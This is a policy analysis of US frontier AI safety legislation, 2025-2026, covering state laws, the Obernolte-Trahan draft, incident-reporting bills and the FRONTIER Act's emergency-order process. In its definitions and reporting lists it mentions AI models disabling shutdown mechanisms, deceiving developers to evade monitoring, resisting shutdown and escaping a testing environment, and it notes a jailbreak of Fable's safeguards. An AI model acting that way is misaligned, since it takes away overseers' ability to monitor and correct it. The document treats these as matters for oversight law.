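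The definition of loss of control is even broader. It lists seven kinds of behavior, and only the last mentions harm. One is an AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which would cover both a customer-service chatbot that praised a competitor against instructions and a model that disabled its own shutdown mechanism.

As the bill stood, this broad definition would have placed little burden on developers, because it only set out what the department should look for. The bill did not require anyone to report an adverse incident or pay a penalty when one occurred. In a reporting law, the same definition would require companies to report a huge number of trivial errors.

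### Objections and answers

The White House was warning at the time that regulation could slow innovation and hurt the United States in its competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The bill also gave the large companies nothing they had sought from the moratorium. It had no preemption clause, so developers would have faced federal testing on top of any state requirements.

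Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, argued that the duty to hand over information, together with the fines, amounted to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. This seems right, since the plan required by the bill was supposed to recommend how to regulate. The commentary also pointed out that the bill provided no new money. Testing the most capable models is expensive, and a program without enough staff would leave developers waiting.

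Others thought testing before release would miss too much. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had urged lawmakers to combine such testing with reports of harm after release, so the government could learn how models behave in use. Biometric Update noted that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had no such reporting system.

The sponsors replied mainly that the government knew too little. Hawley said the program would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks", and Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market without basic testing. The bill's stated purpose was to base later rules on test results, which partly answered people who thought the dangers were speculative, since the tests should show it if they were right. The seven-year limit also made the program easier to defend as an experiment.

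Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, used the companies' own predictions to argue for the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, said that if Silicon Valley was right that AI could supersede human intelligence, Congress needed to get serious about oversight. A company could reject this argument by saying it had exaggerated its predictions, but it would then have to explain the exaggeration to its investors.

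The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, had led the fight for the moratorium. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action after that referral. The sponsors renewed their push in September 2026.

### The definition that Congress borrowed

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. The FRONTIER Act largely copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk ten months later. SB 53's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people or $1 billion for a single incident, and lists the same three kinds of cause.

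The definition lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government and losses in share value, so a $1 billion fall in the value of a company's stock after an accident would not by itself be a catastrophe.

These details came out of bargaining. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers later lowered the number of people but added exemptions, including the one for publicly available information. They also limited some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm, according to a later Assembly analysis.

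Under that last change, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Otherwise, this law may not require a developer to tell the state about a theft it has discovered until it is too late to prevent harm.

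SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, in which they decide for themselves which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them. These larger developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

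Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no regular way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both can be right about California, since a company's published promise gives the attorney general something to enforce, but someone still has to find out if the company breaks it.

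### New York and Illinois

The legislature's June 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act concerned "critical harm", defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after pressure from the technology industry had led to weaker requirements, Andrews reported for IAPP. Lawmakers had agreed to make the changes in 2026.

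Hochul signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first offense and from $30 million to $3 million for a repeat offense. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

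New York still goes further than California in several ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs, so the state can employ specialist staff without relying on its ordinary budget.

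Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reported that both chambers had passed it nearly unanimously in May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to the other two.

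Illinois' main addition is a yearly outside audit. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text that one chamber sends to the other) requires the auditor to check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. It bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit addresses part of the complaint about California, but an honest auditor could still confirm that a company had followed a plan that was itself weak.

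| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

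In early December 2026, only California's law was in force. On November 17, New York's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and large developers had until January 1 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed second RAISE Act would add independent audits and could limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026) summarizes Illinois' penalties and phased start.

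California and New York let their regulators accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with the state's rule, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The engrossed Illinois text would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits. A strong federal law could therefore reduce duplicate reporting without preempting state law.

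### The defense bill and the December order

After the Senate vote in July, the Carnegie Endowment thought the loss of Republican support could deter lawmakers from reviving the moratorium soon. By November 17, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, this time in the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress. The defense bill did not have to meet the budget test for reconciliation bills, but it would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Those who had opposed the moratorium in July had not changed their minds, and Congress passed the defense bill in December without preemption.

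President Trump had already acted on his own, signing an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws, with an exemption for child safety laws. That exemption addressed Blackburn's main objection, but not the objection of governors who opposed preemption itself. The order had no similar exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

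An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the administration could sue a state or threaten to withhold federal money, and it hoped legislators would hold back to avoid either. This worked in some places. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the threat to broadband funding helped persuade Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in 2026, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. The pressure did not work in Illinois or in New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

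## January to June 2026: the Great American AI Act draft

In early 2026, the White House still dealt with AI legislation mainly by trying to stop states from passing it. That began to change in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from wide release. Mythos could find previously unknown software flaws, called zero-day vulnerabilities, and write working code to exploit them. Such a model can help software companies fix their products, but it can also help spies and criminals break into them.

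Officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI began talking about balancing innovation and safety, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. Some considered requiring government approval before a model's release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for new drugs.

### The June executive order

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May version would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence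 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government early access and work with it to choose the trusted partners that would get the model next. Developers that declined would face no penalty, and the order explicitly gave agencies no authority to create a mandatory license.

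Hacking was also the only ability that could bring a model under review. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be reviewed, though Congress had been hearing about biological weapons since 2023.

### What the draft would require

Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill displacing state AI laws, according to Bullock. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that the news about Mythos had motivated her. On June 4 they released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, with the support of two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. The 269-page draft also covered school curricula, research computing and layoffs, but most of the argument was about its rules for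 frontier models and its ban on state laws.

The draft based developers' duties on their revenue. A company that had trained a frontier model and took in more than $50 million in the previous year would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. If it took in more than $500 million, it would also have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework and submit to outside audits. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a frontier model and have no duties under the draft because it had sold almost nothing the year before. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws have no revenue minimum for their basic duties.

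A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for these documents, whereas a company can satisfy California's law with a vague one. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's company, whose framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms.

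The draft would have required developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike California's law, it counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights, any loss of control, and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident, even if no one was hurt. Read literally, the last item covers every successful jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Users find jailbreaks constantly, so the Commerce Department would probably have had to narrow the rule. The draft did not define loss of control, and it left out California's provision on models that deceive their developers.

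The auditors would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by CAISI. Every six months they would check whether a large developer had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were good enough. Illinois requires only the first check.

The draft counted a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. An auditor could not estimate the benefits or the risk with much confidence, and an optimistic enough forecast of the benefits could justify almost any risk. The people harmed by a disaster might also not be the ones who received the benefits.

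The draft would give victims little recourse in court against an auditor that approved a dangerous model. They could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. CAISI would have to revoke the license of an auditor whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, but the harm might already have happened by then.

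A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day it broke the rules, for example by refusing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but it would owe nothing for ignoring the auditor's advice. After an audit, it would only have to describe the corrective steps it had taken, "if any". Bullock thinks that CAISI might have been able to close this gap by regulation, but that courts have grown skeptical of agencies that stretch their powers this way. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix the problem in a later version.

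The draft also gave no official the power to halt a dangerous release. The US attorney general could ask a court to make a company follow the act, which included following the company's own framework, but this would not stop a release that the framework permitted.

### What the states would give up

In exchange for these duties, the draft barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban protected developers of every AI model, including small models that could not cause a catastrophe, even though the safety duties applied to only a few frontier developers.

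The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the loss of the three state frontier laws as "federalization", because their main requirements would become national and state attorneys general could help enforce them. Attorneys general who opted in would receive the incident and audit reports and could sue for penalties. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Under the draft, states could not require stricter audits.

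Bullock expected courts to read the ban more broadly than Trahan's office did. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, the draft would block a state law on the sale of AI products if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

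| State law | Subject | Trahan's office | Bullock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier safety | "Federalized" | Displaced |
| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Displaced | Almost certainly displaced |
| California SB 942 | Marking AI-generated media | Partly displaced | Not discussed |
| Texas TRAIGA | Includes bans on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material | Not discussed | Almost certainly displaced |
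| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Children's safety with chatbots | Not discussed | Uncertain |

Trahan's office promised that general laws on civil rights, privacy and child sexual abuse material would remain in force, and that product liability claims would still be allowed. That would limit the effect in Texas, but it would not protect a provision aimed specifically at AI developers.

The timing also favored the developers. The ban would begin on the day the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and CAISI would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. California's law, already in force, would therefore lapse before most of the federal duties began. The ban and the federal rules would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so states would lose their own laws for three years while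 the federal framework and audit requirements applied for about two.

CAISI's legal basis would expire at the same time. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the center until then, compared with the $15 million it was receiving. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, though CAISI could charge fees to auditors and large developers.

### Who supported the bargain

The sponsors argued that AI needed one set of rules and that only a bipartisan bill would last. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin warns that fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind China. Trahan put more weight on threats to national security and jobs. Peters was more cautious, calling the draft "an encouraging first step" and asking to hear from the people it would affect. Trahan's office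 defended the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to return to the subject.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposes that Congress turn the California, New York and Illinois approach into national law, which the company calls "reverse federalism". This suited OpenAI because it already had to comply with California's law, and a national version would change its obligations less than a new licensing system would. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI to lead on safety. That put it at odds with the White House, which had just given the job of evaluating models to the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

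Some companies and members of Congress opposed the draft, however. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) cites this opposition as a reason many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or on the House floor. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements for companies.

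Safety groups liked some of the duties but mostly opposed the preemption of state laws that came with them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing minimum into a maximum while AI was changing quickly. The group had started running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before she released the draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempted, and that state laws already did far more than the draft for children and consumers.

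This objection had defeated the 2025 moratorium, and the draft did little to answer it. Parents worried about chatbots would lose some state protections, or at least see them delayed by lawsuits, in return for audits of risks that threaten more than 50 people. The House Democrats' AI commission objected on different grounds, saying the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

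On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test it and approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Mythos or Fable models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone.

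The immediate reason for the restrictions was a jailbreak. Another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

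Outsiders had reason to wonder about the motive, because earlier in the year the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Still, the danger Lutnick described was plausible, since Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities.

The legal basis was weaker. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export law and on rules about foreign military intelligence. But users reach models like Fable over the internet without receiving the software, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access was not an export. Congress was considering a separate bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some members thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued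 to overturn the order.

Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees on June 26, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days, and the government had never passed a rule on when it would impose them or what a company must do to get them lifted.

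Obernolte and Trahan's draft came out eight days before the order. Under the draft, the jailbreak would probably have counted as a critical safety incident, and Anthropic would have had 15 days to report it. CAISI could then have demanded an extra audit, but could not have taken Fable offline. The revised bill in July added a power to suspend models in an emergency.

The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also fit poorly with the danger that worried Lutnick. It counted a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If a foreign intelligence officer used Fable to find a flaw and then carried out the attack personally, the attack might fall outside the definition, however much damage it caused. It would more clearly qualify if the officer let the model run the whole attack.

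### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

Writing for the Institute for Law and AI, Charlie Bullock argued that the order against Anthropic showed why Congress needed to act. If it didn't, he said, officials would keep improvising with laws meant for other purposes, and companies would have no fair process. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also uses the episode to show how uncertain developers and the government were without a statute.

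Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought that enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good. His strongest argument for it was that licensing auditors and writing technical rules would give officials practice before they needed it. If AI became a serious national security problem within a few years, he argued, only the federal government would have the staff and powers to deal with it, and it could not build them in a few weeks.

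He used Illinois to show what federal rules could add. Developers there will choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors an incentive to be lenient, and the state law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules to prevent this. Under the draft, CAISI could set standards for independence and take away licenses. This would help, though large developers would still choose which auditor to hire. The benefit would also depend on the Commerce Department taking the job seriously, and Bullock noted that Lutnick had generally been skeptical about AI safety.

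He weighed these benefits against the laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As models become more capable, states may want protections that no legislature would pass today, and the draft would forbid many of them in advance. He found the expiry date only partly reassuring, because Congress might renew a weak compromise rather than negotiate a better one.

Bullock would have accepted a narrower deal in which federal rules on frontier audits, transparency and incidents replaced only state laws on the same subjects. He expected most safety advocates to support that or stay neutral. He also wanted protection for employees who reported serious dangers even if their company had broken no law. The draft protected only those who reported violations of federal law, so a company could fire an employee for warning the government about a dangerous but legal training run.

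### The AI Incident Reporting Act

On June 25, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) (H.R. 9477), which covers only reporting. It would require developers to tell the Commerce Secretary about dangerous behavior, abilities or security failures within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that they had occurred. The deadline would be shorter for imminent or continuing dangers. The bill predates the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

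The list of reportable events is long:

- a model trying to deceive its operators, avoid oversight or resist being shut down
- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt with a credible chance of success
- an ability to give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- an ability, shown without prompting, to greatly speed up AI research in ways that could threaten national security or public safety
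- a near miss that ended safely only through luck or someone else's actions.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It also makes a dangerous ability reportable in itself, while the Obernolte–Trahan draft required a report only after a security breach, a failed safeguard or a loss of control. A developer that discovered Mythos-like hacking skills during testing would have to tell the government within a week, even if it had never released the model.

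Developers would not have to report bad behavior that appeared only in a test designed to provoke it, as long as the model was not in public use and the result did not suggest it would behave the same way if it were. Without this exception, careful testers would have to file more reports than careless ones. But developers would have to judge what a test result suggested about real use, which is often the hardest part of testing.

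The bill would let the Commerce Secretary choose the covered models based on their abilities rather than on training compute alone. The law could therefore cover a small but dangerous model. But developers would not know whether it applied to them until the Secretary wrote the rules, up to 180 days after enactment. Failing to report could cost up to $2 million a day.

To encourage honest reporting, Moran's bill would stop governments from using a company's report to regulate it or punish it for the underlying event. They could still act on the report to prevent a danger, and could punish the company using evidence they found independently. Congressional leaders would learn of urgent reports within 48 hours. The bill contained no audit requirement and no general ban on state AI laws, so it avoided the main dispute over the Obernolte–Trahan draft. However, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting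 Act* (2026) lists Moran as its only sponsor.

A week earlier, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, had introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) (H.R. 9333) with one Republican and one other Democrat. The bill would have NIST set up a voluntary system for reporting flaws in AI.

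## July 2026: what the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the frontier AI part of their June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill is 74 pages long, about a quarter of the draft's length. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the ban on state laws and added a provision letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model.

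The four other members who had backed the draft signed on again. Their statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. Scott Franklin stressed how few companies the bill would affect. Suhas Subramanyam spoke of "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could pass, even if this one was "not perfect". Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week.

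### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that harms more than 50 people or does $1 billion in property damage, and if it arises in one of three ways: the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without supervision; or it escapes control. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, the model must materially contribute to the harm, and the danger must come from a frontier developer developing, storing, using or deploying the model. Storage is included because an unreleased model can still be stolen. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count toward the $1 billion, but a fall in share prices could not.

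The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model played no material part in the harm. It also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). If other foundation models counted as sources, a developer could claim this exclusion whenever a rival's model provided much the same information.

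Unlike California's list of weapons, the FRONTIER Act's includes cyber weapons. This brings in attacks that a person carries out with a model's help, which the June definition could have missed. But the bill does not define a cyber weapon, so a developer would have to guess whether a single working exploit is one.

Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incidents: someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization; a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm; a developer loses control of a model; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

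Only the second kind requires harm. A developer that discovered a theft of weights would have to report it even if the thief had done nothing with them, whereas California's law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The sponsors took the item on deception from the state laws and dropped the June draft's item on failed safeguards, which would have covered every successful jailbreak. The jailbreak behind the June order against Anthropic might therefore not have been reportable, unless officials treated it as a loss of control, a term the bill does not define.

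### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The sponsors kept the June draft's central safety standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, if two models each have a 2% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, each has an expected loss of $100 billion. The one with expected benefits of $150 billion would pass, while the other, with the same precautions but expected benefits of $60 billion, would fail. Its developer could still pass by cutting the chance of disaster to 1%, which would reduce the expected loss to $50 billion. The standard therefore lets a more useful model pass with weaker safeguards, whereas a fixed limit on risk would treat both models alike.

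The comparison also includes every anticipated benefit but only the harms that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model were likely to contribute to hundreds of deaths, one or two at a time, those deaths would not be included as risks.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that companies with a strong incentive to release risky models would make this judgment themselves. ARI is right about the decision to release. A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would make its own judgment for the largest companies, but it could do so after the model was in use. The bill does not apply the standard to smaller developers.

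### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the company's revenue. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Including companies regardless of revenue closes one gap in the June draft, which would have placed no duties on a start-up with almost no sales.

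A *large* frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A *very large* one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. These totals include affiliates, and the spending total includes security and evaluation, however the company's accountants record it. A company's status can change on the first day of any month.

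A company is in the top tier only if both figures are high enough, which leaves another gap. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue and still not reach the top tier. Such a company would be in the bottom tier, because its revenue would be below $50 million, and could train the world's most capable model without writing a frontier AI framework. King would let either figure put a company in the top tier. He would also let the government cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities, regardless of how much computing went into them.

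### What one company would have to do

Imagine a company called Larkfield that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months it has taken in $8 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development, so it is a very large frontier developer and has the duties of all three tiers:

- Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk.
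- Report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Larkfield must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.
- Publish and follow a frontier AI framework that meets minimum standards set by the Commerce Department, review it every year, and publicly justify any major change within 30 days.
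- Register with the Commerce Department every year, disclose its main owners and pay a fee.
- Send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- Hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework.
- Hire a licensed IVO to assess, at least every six months, whether its precautions are good enough.

If Larkfield's revenue had been $3 billion, it would be a large developer and would not need the IVO. With revenue of $30 million, it would have only the first two duties.

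King compares the auditor to a teacher who checks that a student has answered the question, and the IVO to one who judges whether the argument is sound. The auditor needs no license but must be competent and have no financial interest in Larkfield, and its fee cannot depend on the result. An IVO needs a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would assess the company's internal use of its models as well as the models it sells.

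Each IVO report would go to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time. Within 14 days, Larkfield would have to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. By day 30, Larkfield would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

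If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

Larkfield could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, withholding records or failing to respond to a report, but not for responding that it planned to do very little. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law or proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The FRONTIER Act would not require adequate precautions either, because an outsider would judge Larkfield's precautions and tell the government the result, but Larkfield would not have to improve them.

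The government could intervene only if the danger were imminent. An IVO that found imminent danger would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's emergency power would also cover developers in the lower tiers, but no one would have the same duty to refer cases involving them.

### An emergency order, day by day

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could stop short of shutting down the whole model by cutting off particular customers, banning a particular use, or allowing access only with certain safeguards.

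Before acting, the Secretary would normally have to warn Larkfield and give it a chance to fix the problem and respond. If the danger left no time for this, the Secretary could act first and explain why in writing. The process would then run as follows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. It takes effect immediately. |
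| 3 | Four congressional committees must have a copy by now. |
| 10 | Last day for Larkfield to request an expedited hearing. |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if Larkfield made its request on day 10. |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has made it final. |

Larkfield could shorten this by requesting a hearing early. A provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that comes before day 45. If Larkfield asked for a hearing on day 1 and the Secretary decided on day 31, the order would end on day 38 unless a final order had replaced it.

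At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show Larkfield the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision.

The deadlines would also put some pressure on the Secretary, who could issue a final order only with a full written finding, after deciding any hearing request, and while the provisional order was still in force. If Larkfield waited until day 10 to request a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide the request, five days would remain to issue the final order. A Secretary who missed the deadline could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

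If the final order came on day 42, it would last 90 days, until day 132. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on renewals. Larkfield could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift it once Larkfield met the conditions stated in the order or the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

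Until a final order replaced a provisional one, Larkfield could challenge the provisional order in court only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional. A shutdown as short as the 18 days Anthropic faced in June could therefore end without a judge reviewing the evidence. After a final order, Larkfield could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, which leaves officials considerable room for error on technical questions.

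Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. A person who willfully violated one, or directed someone else to, could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison. The order would also bind outsiders who knowingly helped Larkfield evade it, which could include a cloud company that kept running the model. Larkfield could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model, because an order normally covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the original model's outputs.

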